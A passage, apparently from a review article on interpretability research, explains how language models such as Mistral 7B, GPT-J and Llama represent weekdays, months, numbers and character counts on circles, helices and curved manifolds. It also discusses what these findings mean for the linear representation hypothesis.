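GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, which would give about 7 correct answers for days and 12 for months, so it has the circular representations but can't do the arithmetic. Mistral 7B failed all seven prompts that ask for the day seven days later, where the answer is the starting day. The two larger models also did no better than chance when the same kind of problem was written with numbers, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

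The intervention changed the activation vector at the token for the starting day. The researchers first fitted a linear probe that maps the five leading principal components to the day's position on a unit circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the vector's position in the probe's plane to Thursday's point and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. They used only the label "Thursday", never an activation vector from a Thursday prompt. If later layers use the plane, the model should now complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday".

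They repeated this for every prompt and every alternative starting point, making 294 edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months. The measure was the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the original answer and for the new one. They compared the edit with three others:

- replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt that has the new starting day
- replacing only its five leading principal components and leaving the rest alone
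- replacing the whole vector with the average over all prompts, which removes the starting day without putting in another.

In the early layers of both larger models, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector, which is roughly the most one could expect. It usually worked better than replacing the five components, but the comparison is uneven because the circle edit also averaged away other traces of the original day, which the five-component edit left in place. The effect of changing the circle faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

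The result shows that the plane is sufficient to set the starting day, but not that two dimensions are necessary, because none of the comparisons restricted the edit to a single direction. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on the smallest subspace that gives the right answers when its contents are swapped between prompts. They rejected it as their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out a search without labels.

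A probe can easily fit a circle to seven points, so the plane from the SAE search is a better check. The researchers projected layer 8 of Mistral 7B onto that plane, where the days again formed a circle, and fitted a probe inside it. Editing this circle gave an average score difference of −2.01, where negative values favor the new answer. Editing the plane they had fitted to the task gave −2.58. When they used the same two planes to edit layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the task plane gave 0.029, or no effect. The SAE plane therefore captured something that nearby layers share, even though the researchers had not derived it from these prompts.

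They also moved the activation vector to points off the circle, using radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles. In layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the pattern of answers implied that the angle encodes the starting day. If the model stored the day as a number along a line, moving the vector outward would change the day.

#### From the circle to the answer

Knowing where the model stores the starting day does not explain how it computes the answer. Engels and colleagues found another circle at the prompt's last token. They subtracted from Mistral's activation vectors everything that a regression could predict from the starting day and the delay separately, and the remainder formed a clear circle of answer days. They suggested that the models might compute the answer using trigonometry, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do.

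*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B. To find the month six months after August, this model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. The researchers copied part of the activation vector from problems such as "6 + 8 =" into questions about months. The model then gave the month matching the sum about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Copying in the other direction made it answer addition problems with sums such as 14, and never with a month.

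The order of the steps across layers also doesn't fit a rotation of the month circle. The model combines the inputs at layer 18, but a probe finds no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's role in the addition to 28 neurons, which also take part in the weekday and month tasks. Removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

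These results weaken the claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in such tasks. A model can represent the starting month on a circle but do the addition elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism they found may not extend to other models, so Mistral 7B could still work differently. Their results don't support the one-direction claim either, because the intermediate sum also lies on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

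### Between Monday and Tuesday

In the circles found by the SAE search, the points cluster at the seven days or the twelve months, with mostly empty space between clusters. Seven exact points are awkward for the definition of irreducibility, because its formula for a mixture requires only that part of the distribution lie on a line and the rest elsewhere, and a line through any two days contains two-sevenths of the distribution. Points spread around the whole circle would avoid this problem. Engels and colleagues did not require continuity, but noted that a continuous circle would have a lower mixture index and be more convincing as a representation of time.

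They tested whether the circle represents time continuously, using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, they projected the activation vectors onto the plane of the seven plain days. "Very early" moved a day toward the previous one and "very late" moved it toward the next, as one would expect of a continuous representation. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

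In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found that they were small and had little to do with time. Across 22 clock times, the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighboring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days by similar amounts. The model represented clock time mostly outside the weekday plane, where 99.8% of the variation between hours lay.

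Interventions supported the same conclusion. The prompts ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's representation halfway to its neighbor changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along the "late minus early" direction, which lies off the ring, made the predicted time 1.1 hours later, and a step in the opposite direction made it 1.8 hours earlier.

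Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect a late layer. Earlier work suggests that networks respond weakly to small changes near naturally occurring activation vectors and more strongly to changes in the gaps between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, steps along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between the days as at the days. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the weekday ring is better understood as seven separate states arranged in a circle.

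They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark genuine states. They also tested only weekdays, which have seven distinct values, so a continuous quantity such as color may behave differently. But the experiments on clock time don't depend on the sensitivity measure, and they are enough to undermine the continuity test. Seven separate states in a circle still span a plane, but the claim that the circle is irreducible loses the support that continuity would have given it.

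### How common such features are

Engels and colleagues found only three convincing circles in GPT-2 and two in Mistral 7B, and did not know why there were so few. They suggested that they might have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, that most multidimensional features might need more than two dimensions, that the clustering might miss some, or that there might not be many. Their method favors shapes that a person can recognize in two-dimensional projections. Mendel's post calls this concern the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to see. Researchers already knew that small networks use circles for modular addition, so they were ready to notice circles.

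Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give reasons to think the search missed some multidimensional features. They wrote sets of prompts that each vary one quantity and found curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B for colors, ages and temperatures, as well as for days. They also found that SAEs tend to break such curves into fragments, with some dictionary vectors responding to a small part of the curve and others overlapping. Engels and colleagues clustered dictionary vectors by similarity of direction, which may fail to group the fragments of a single curve.

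Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped dictionary vectors by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered known curves and found new ones. In a comment on Mendel's post, one of the researchers behind the original search said they had also tried grouping vectors by how often they are active together, but found no interesting clusters. The success of such a method therefore seems to depend on its details. Researchers have found more curved features since 2024, but they still have no estimate of what share of a model's features are curved.

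The definitions are statistical, so they describe how points are distributed and not what the network does with them. The distribution depends on the choice of texts, so a feature's classification can change with that choice. Replacing the exact conditions with indices makes the result a matter of degree, which Engels and colleagues call "possibly subjective".

### Which versions the circles refute

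If the feature is the day of the week, a variable with seven values, the circles refute the one-direction claim. The days lie at different angles in a plane, editing that plane changes the model's answers, and no single direction captures their cyclic order. The claim can hold only if one counts the features differently, for example by treating Monday and Tuesday as separate features with their own directions. The spokes that Gupta and colleagues describe fit this reading quite well. But neighboring days on a regular heptagon have a cosine similarity of 0.62, far from the 0 of perpendicular directions, so one would still have to explain the overlap, perhaps by correlations between single-direction features.

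A few circular features don't refute Smith's version of the strong claim, that the "vast majority" of features are directions, because they are weak evidence about the overall proportion. They also don't challenge the claim that some features are directions, or the three notions of Park and colleagues, which cover only concepts with two opposed values.

The subspace claim holds if it allows subspaces of at least two dimensions for the circle, or three for the whole cone. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense, and call them non-linear only because the subspace has more than one dimension.

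Their own multidimensional hypothesis has weaker support, and they describe the evidence for it as preliminary. The hypothesis requires features to lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The search cannot test this requirement because it separates dictionary vectors by their similarity, which makes the clusters nearly perpendicular largely by construction.

For the additive claim, the scaling condition agrees with the sweep over radius and angle, in which the angle determined the day. Gupta and colleagues add evidence that a shorter vector represents the same day with less confidence. They used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became less certain, the activation vectors moved inward along the spoke of one of the two days. When both days were equally likely, the radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence committed to one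 day, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed.

Gupta and colleagues also partially tested whether the vectors for the text and the day add. They took tens of thousands of web-page excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced the final word with each of the other days. If the vectors add, changing the text should shift all seven days by the same amount. Subtracting each text's average over the seven days reduced the scatter within a day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring. Addition therefore accounts for most of the effect of context in this plane, though some of the remaining scatter may come from interaction between the text and the day.

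## Measuring how large a subspace helices and counting curves need

The circles that represent days and months fit in a plane, or in three dimensions if intensity is included, so they do little to challenge the subspace claim. Numbers and text positions are harder cases because a model may have to distinguish a hundred or more ordered values. Researchers have found that the curves representing these quantities span more dimensions than a circle does. The number of dimensions matters because a subspace claim that sets no limit on dimension is compatible with any result.

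### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how language models add two whole numbers between 0 and 99. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 possible problems correctly. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, because its layers have a simpler design.

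They first ran GPT-J on single numbers and looked for regularities in the activation vectors after the first layer. From 0 to 99, the vectors moved steadily along one direction as the number grew. The vectors also had components that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. An ordinary helix, such as a coil spring, combines these patterns, since it goes around a circle while advancing along an axis. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a generalized helix, in which several circles share one axis:

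helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T<sub>1</sub>), sin(2πa/T<sub>1</sub>), …, cos(2πa/T<sub>4</sub>), sin(2πa/T<sub>4</sub>)]

The brackets hold nine numbers computed from a. The matrix C assigns each of them a vector in activation space, and helix(a) is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its number. The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers included 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 to a is a tenth of a turn, so 27 sits at the same angle as 7 and 17, which is 252°, and the angle gives the last digit. On the circle with period 100, the numbers go around once over the whole range.

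A circle normally takes two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. With a period of 2, however, the sine is sin(πa), which is zero for every whole number a, so only the cosine is left, alternating between 1 and −1. The nine-term helix therefore occupies at most eight dimensions, far fewer than the 99 that a hundred vectors can span after their average is subtracted.

#### Replacing a number with its helix

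To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark saved the activation vector for the first number in a problem such as 27 + 35. They then ran the model on a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the saved one. If the helix contains the information the model uses to add, the score (logit) of the original answer, 62, should rise. They compared the helix with the whole saved vector, its nine leading principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for each approximation, as a percentage of the rise from the whole vector.

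| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole vector. It did better than the first nine principal components, even though these capture more of the variation in the vectors than any other nine dimensions. So the directions with the most variation are not always the ones a model uses. The polynomial did much worse than the helix with the same number of terms, so the shape matters as well as the number of terms.

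Several checks are evidence against overfitting. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect on the answers. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the remaining 20%. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation vector damaged the model's addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

The principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. GPT-J therefore seems to store information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture. Eight dimensions are nearly enough to represent numbers as used in addition, but may be too few to represent numbers in general.

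Researchers have also reported a three-dimensional spiral for the elements of the periodic table. A helix is a natural shape for them because atomic number increases steadily while chemical properties recur. But the rows of the table differ in length, so no single period could describe the recurrence exactly.

#### Adding by rotation

Angles on a circle add the way numbers do. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252° and 35 is at 180°. Their sum is 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the angle for 2, the last digit of 27 + 35 = 62. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 126°, and their sum, 223.2°, is the angle for 62. Earlier work on small networks named this method the Clock algorithm.

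In GPT-J, attention heads, which copy information between tokens, bring the two helices to the last token of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The non-linear parts of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The step from two helices to one is the least understood. "Two days later" is a fixed rotation, which weighted sums can perform, but here both numbers vary, and the formula

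cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

requires multiplying them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model computes something like this but could not isolate the computation. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which may use additional methods.

Adding positions on a line would be simpler, so they tested that too. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then added the positions of pairs of numbers on the line and chose the number nearest to the result. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Even with an R² of 0.997, the typical error for numbers from 0 to 99 is about 1.6, which is more than the gap between neighbors. The circles with short periods separate neighbors much more clearly.

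### Counting characters in a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a language model trained on them learns to predict the breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example with an implied limit of 50 characters, the model writes "tin" where the word fits but starts a new line where the next word would be "aluminum". It has to estimate how many characters the line contains from tokens that aren't labeled with their length, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

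The researchers averaged the activation vectors at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95% of their variance, a measure of how far they spread out. A linear probe trained after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own might suggest that the count lies along one direction.

The model uses this six-dimensional subspace to predict line breaks. Replacing the subspace's contents with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace had a large effect on prediction only where the next token was a line break.

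#### Why the curve ripples

Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would make them easy to tell apart but would take 150 dimensions. A single direction would take only one, but neighboring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. This is awkward because the model repeatedly rescales its activation vectors. A circle keeps all the vectors the same length, but 150 counts would be only 2.4° apart, and neighbors would have a cosine similarity above 0.999.

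A curve can separate neighboring points better by rippling through extra dimensions. In a smaller example, twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, and neighboring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Adding a second circle of the same size, in two new dimensions, that goes around twice a year lowers the similarity to 0.68. Adding a third, in two more dimensions, that goes around three times a year lowers it to 0.46. The months are then easier to tell apart, but the code uses six dimensions instead of two.

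The extra circles also make similarity rebound as months get farther apart. With all three circles, similarity is −0.33 for months two steps apart but rises to 0 for months four steps apart. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* calls this "ringing" and reports it for the character counts in Haiku.

The researchers argue that ringing follows from limited space. They started with 150-dimensional vectors, each similar only to its close neighbors, and computed the five-dimensional approximation with the smallest squared error in the similarities. The similarities then showed ringing, and the points formed a rippled curve. A simulation gave the same result when 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbors and repelled the others. These models make the ripples unsurprising, but training a language model does not directly minimize the squared error in the similarities.

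#### Detecting the end of the line

Haiku represents the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, compare the two curves at each token. Their weights rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before this rotation, the probe vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the similarity is close to 1 where the count is a little below the width. The heads then respond strongly near the end of a line, whatever the width is.

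A one-dimensional code would not allow this. An attention head compares two vectors with a dot product, which in one dimension just multiplies two numbers. For a line width of 50, the counts 40, 50 and 60 would give 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000, so the product would not peak at the end of the line. On a unit circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the points, so it is largest when they match, and a rotation can move this peak.

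One boundary head's output is still ambiguous because it is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Several heads with different offsets together produce a curve for the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance. The smaller range of this number may explain why it needs fewer dimensions than the character count.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate combined vectors where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers placed this boundary using average vectors and tested it on real text. When they compared a random position that had a line break with one that didn't, the position with the break scored higher 91% of the time. A weighted sum is therefore enough for much of the final decision,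 even though the two quantities lie on curves.

### Why text produces circles and curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words appear near each other. They start with word vectors, whose training depends only on such counts. If P<sub>i</sub> is the frequency of word i and P<sub>ij</sub> is how often words i and j occur together, the vectors approximately encode

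M<sub>ij</sub> = log( P<sub>ij</sub> / (P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>) ).

This number is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

The derivation assumes that for two months, M depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March then have the same value as June and August. The researchers call this translation symmetry, and they found that it describes the statistics of English Wikipedia well. The derivation has four steps:

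1. Write the values of M for the twelve months as a 12×12 table. Because of the symmetry, each row is the row above it shifted by one place.
2. The basic patterns (eigenvectors) of any such table are waves. Shifting a wave by one month gives a combination of the cosine and sine with the same frequency, so each frequency forms a unit that the shift preserves.
3. Training the word vectors assigns each wave to a principal component, and stronger waves get larger components. For a month at angle θ, the coordinates are a<sub>1</sub>cos θ, a<sub>1</sub>sin θ, a<sub>2</sub>cos 2θ, a<sub>2</sub>sin 2θ and so on.
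4. M changes gradually with distance, so slow waves are the strongest. The first two coordinates form a circle, and the faster waves add ripples.

Historical years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with slightly different frequencies. The predicted shapes matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The curve for years had kinks around the two world wars. Unusually many articles cover these periods, which breaks the symmetry.

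When Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrence statistics for all pairs of months, the months still formed a circle in word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Other words supply the order, since "ski" is common near "December" and "beach" near "August". In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle.

The proofs apply to word vectors. Language models also use context, for example to distinguish the month "May" from the verb, and the theory does not describe how they do this. But it could explain why GPT-2 has calendar circles even though it cannot do calendar arithmetic. The circles could come from the statistics of text, without the model using them to calculate anything.

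Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can recover position from these waves. A weighted sum of sines can approximate a straight line, and adding frequencies improves the approximation. The probe's R² of 0.985 for character counts is therefore compatible with a curve in six dimensions and does not show that the count lies along one direction.

### Counting dimensions by frequency

The number of dimensions a cyclic feature needs depends on the frequencies of its waves. Each frequency usually takes two dimensions, as each circle of the helix does. For twelve months, the frequencies from one to five cycles a year take ten dimensions in total. A wave with six cycles a year alternates from month to month, so it takes only one dimension, like the helix's period of 2. All six frequencies together take eleven dimensions.

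How many of these matter depends on how quickly the faster waves weaken. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential function fits the fall in M with distance well. The table applies this function to twelve months in the limit where M falls very gradually, which puts as much of the variance in the slow waves as the function allows. The table is an illustration, not a measurement from a model.

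| Frequencies included | Dimensions | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 63% |
| 1–2 | 4 | 79% |
| 1–3 | 6 | 88% |
| 1–4 | 8 | 93% |
| 1–5 | 10 | 98% |
| 1–6 | 11 | 100% |

Even in this case, the circle accounts for less than two-thirds of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot of the months can look like a complete circle while much of the representation lies outside the plot. Olah suspected that this might be true of real manifolds, and the symmetry derivation gives a reason to expect it.

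Any twelve vectors fit in eleven dimensions once you subtract their average, so the claim that months need at most eleven dimensions is true of every possible arrangement. If all the frequencies were equally strong, every month would be equally far from every other, and the distances would not reflect calendar order. A claim that a set of values needs few dimensions is informative only if its limit is well below the number of values minus one. The claims about numbers and character counts meet this condition, with eight dimensions out of a possible 99 and six out of a possible 149.

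These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different criteria. The six dimensions for character counts capture 95% of the variance between averages, and a stricter threshold would give a larger number. The eight dimensions for numbers come from a chosen formula that works in interventions. As the addition experiment showed, one set of directions can have less variance than another but affect the model's answers more. A limit on dimension is therefore testable only when paired with a criterion, such as a share of the variance or of an intervention's effect.

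### Finding curves among other features

Activation vectors contain many features at once, so a curve for one of them is hard to see unless the researcher holds the others fixed. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces a method for this problem, the Manifold Probe. An ordinary linear probe predicts a quantity that the researcher has chosen, such as the year. Modell's probe also searches for the quantity. It looks for a smooth function f of the year z, along with weights w and a constant b, such that

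f(z) ≈ w · x + b.

The method first finds the function that x predicts best, then the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For months on a circle, it would find the cosine and the sine. A second regression then finds each function's direction in activation space, and the functions and directions together describe the curve.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7B, using the titles and release dates of 29,503 songs, movies and books from 1950 to 2020. The function that the model represented most precisely was close to the year itself, and an ordinary probe for the year would have found only this one. Other functions rose and fell over the period, and some combinations of them separated the decades.

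The method assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation vector. This is doubtful for songs and movies, since genres and styles change over time. Part of the curve could therefore reflect genre or style instead of the date. The method also needs labeled examples, possibly tens of thousands for the largest models.

Bhalla and colleagues group dictionary vectors without labels. Their statistical model discounts vectors that are active on almost every text. One of the new curves it found represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround because many dictionary vectors respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the groups.

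### Steering along the curve and across it

If a feature lies on a curve, a straight path between two of its values passes through points that may not represent any value. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested what happens at such points. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activation vectors formed a curve.

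They then edited the model's last-layer vectors in two ways to try to shift the mean of its distribution from 300 to 500. One edit moved the vectors in a straight line, by adding half the difference between the average vectors for means of 700 and 300. The other moved them along a smooth curve fitted through the average vectors for intermediate means. Both edits moved the mean toward 500, but the straight edit also made the distribution much wider, while the curved edit kept the standard deviation close to 100.

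The task itself does not require a curve. Apart from a constant, the scores that produce a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ are

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²)

for each number x. With σ fixed, these change linearly with μ. If one ignores the rescaling step before the output, last-layer vectors along a straight line could therefore have given every mean with the same spread. The curve is a property of what the model learned.

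Other experiments tested only edits that follow the curve. Bhalla and colleagues moved activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, as they did when the model named colors from their numerical codes or described temperatures in words. A shifting mixture of "Wednesday" and "Thursday" would produce the same smooth change, so the weekday result does not show that the model represents times between the days. Gupta and colleagues also found clock time mostly outside the weekday plane.

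Modell steered Llama 2-7B by adding points from a three-dimensional curve of years to the activation vector at the end of a title. The edits sometimes made the model give a release year within two years of the target. They worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onward. The model still nearly always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

### Whether curvature counts against linearity

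Modell considers these curves compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, a representation is linear if later layers can extract useful quantities from it with weighted sums, and the shape of the curve determines which quantities they can extract. Later layers can extract the cosine and sine of an angle from a circle, and each further frequency lets them make finer distinctions. The line-breaking results fit this view because the boundary heads align two curves with a linear map.

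Bhalla and colleagues place the same geometry outside the hypothesis, which they take to mean that each concept is a ray, a direction with a strength. They propose a more general formula, in which an activation vector is a sum of points from several manifolds:

x = f<sub>1</sub>(m<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(m<sub>2</sub>) + …

Here m<sub>1</sub> is a position on the first manifold, and f<sub>1</sub> gives its vector. The usual hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. They argue that distances between points on a curve carry meaning, which a theory about directions leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly treat the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis.

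Both sides accept that the curves exist and can add to other features, so they mostly disagree about which claim should be called the linear representation hypothesis. Curvature counts against the one-direction claim if the feature is the number, the character count or the mean, because one direction cannot do what the experiments attribute to the curve. It does not count against a subspace claim that allows enough dimensions. Two dimensions would be too few for the helix and the character count, but ten would be enough for both by the criteria used to measure them.

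The failure of straight-line steering is also no evidence against the additive claim. If φ(300) and φ(500) are the vectors for two means, the additive claim implies that subtracting φ(300) and adding φ(500) changes the first mean into the second, and the result lies on the curve. The point halfway between φ(300) and φ(700) is not the vector of any mean, so the additive claim implies nothing about it. The failure instead contradicts the one-direction claim, which assumes that moving further along one steering vector changes only the mean.

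Another result from Sarfati and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim that features add. They fitted one curve for the mean, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another for the standard deviation, with the mean fixed at 500. If the two features add, a step along the first curve plus a step along the second should give the vector for any combination of mean and standard deviation. The predicted points did not match the actual ones. The researchers suggest that the mean and standard deviation may interact non-linearly, though they allow that another way of dividing up the surface might work. Someone defending addition could treat the whole distribution as a single feature on a curved surface, but would need a reason besides the failed prediction.

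## Testing whether circles are built from single-direction features

Someone defending the one-direction claim against the circle of months can treat each month as a separate feature with its own direction, but must then explain why the directions overlap and why they are arranged in calendar order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* attributes both the overlap and the order to which words appear together in text.

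### How twelve directions can form a circle

To study this, the researchers needed a network whose features they knew in advance. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them each passage contained. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. Each word has a single vector w, and the compressed form of a passage is the sum of its words' vectors. The network rebuilds the value for word *i* as

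ReLU( |w<sub>i</sub>|²f<sub>i</sub> + (w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>)f<sub>j</sub> + (w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>k</sub>)f<sub>k</sub> + … + b<sub>i</sub> )

Here f is 1 for a word in the passage and 0 for any other, b<sub>i</sub> is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term comes from the word itself. The terms for the other words, *j*, *k* and so on, are called interference.

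Every word in this network has exactly one vector, so the one-direction claim is true of it by design. The twelve month vectors still formed a circle when the researchers plotted their first two principal components. The months follow a similar circular pattern in the passages, where January appears with February and December more often than with August. A circle in a plot is therefore compatible with single-direction features.

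In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, interference is noise that the network has to remove, but interference can be useful when features are correlated. In an idealized example, twelve month vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. In a text about winter, each month's activity, measured relative to its average, follows a cosine that falls from 1 for January to 0.87 for February and December, 0.5 for March and November, and eventually −1 for July. January's own term contributes only 1/6 to its reconstruction. February and December contribute 0.125 each, and July contributes another 1/6 because both its activity and its dot product with January are negative. All twelve contributions add up to 1, the correct value for January.

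More generally, if the data fit within the compressed space, a linear autoencoder's interference on feature *i* equals (1 − |w<sub>i</sub>|²)f<sub>i</sub>, so it is proportional to the feature's correct value. Real text fits only approximately, and the ReLU and a negative constant suppress much of the remaining error. Overlapping vectors also allow smaller weights. The squared lengths in the example add up to 2, compared with 12 for twelve separate vectors of length one. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors the overlapping arrangement.

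The autoencoder trained on Wikipedia used interference in this way. "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly canceled out when added together. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

The researchers also trained a linear decoder to recover the months from the compressed vectors. It reached an R² of 0.98, although no two month vectors were perpendicular. A linear decoder could not recover twelve words that appear in many combinations from only two numbers, so the month vectors must also differ in dimensions that the circular plot leaves out. A three-dimensional plot shows ripples in the circle.

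#### More room, less circle

Whether a network learns a circle depends on how much it has to compress its input. Small autoencoders trained on twelve artificial features with circular correlations learned a circle when they had fewer than six hidden dimensions. With six to ten, they arranged the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, they gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The months in the Wikipedia autoencoder also became nearly perpendicular as the compressed space grew, while Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their ordered arrangement at larger sizes than the months did.

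In word vectors, by contrast, the derivation by Karkada and colleagues shows that the circle exists even when the vectors have as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. The training objective requires related words to overlap, because it makes dot products match co-occurrence statistics. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, and overlap lets it use fewer dimensions. It is unclear which case is closer to a large language model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also learned a circle of months, but its task of tracking which words had appeared so far was much like the autoencoder's.

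### Presence codes and value codes

Correlations cannot explain every circle, because networks trained on modular addition arrange numbers in circles even when every pair of numbers appears together equally often. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* therefore distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as "this token is the word cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear function can read off, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle.

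The researchers tested value codes in two small networks. One added numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The other received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to say which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. For each network, they then kept only the subspace containing the value codes (sines and cosines for the numbers, coordinates for the cities), or removed only that subspace.

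| Network | Unedited | Only value codes kept | Value codes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 93.99% | 3.11% |
| City directions | 97.94% | 93.16% | 22.43% |

Keeping only the value codes discarded over 90% of the dimensions, so these few directions contain most of the information the networks use. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time for the numbers and 12.5% for the cities.

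With value codes, one can describe a circle as two single-direction features. On a clock face with 12 at angle 0, the number 1 is at 30°, and its vector is

(0.87, 0.5) = 0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1).

A circle can be split into two directions, one encoding the cosine of the angle and the other the sine. This satisfies the one-direction claim if a feature's strength can be any quantity, including a negative one. But any k-dimensional subspace can be split the same way into k directions, each encoding one value. The one-direction claim then allows everything the subspace claim allows, including planes.

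The choice of axes is also arbitrary. Measuring angles from 1 o'clock instead of 12 gives a different pair of directions that describes the same circle equally well. East–west and north–south are natural axes for cities because knowing a city's longitude barely helps predict its latitude. But the sine and cosine of an angle constrain each other, which is why Engels and colleagues count a circle as irreducible.

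The ablations remove the whole plane, and with it both the sine and the cosine, so they do not show that the network treats the two as separate features. In Mistral 7B, the angle seems to be the better description, at least for weekdays, because it determined the day even when Engels and colleagues changed the radius, which also changed the sine and the cosine.

### A theory of atomic features

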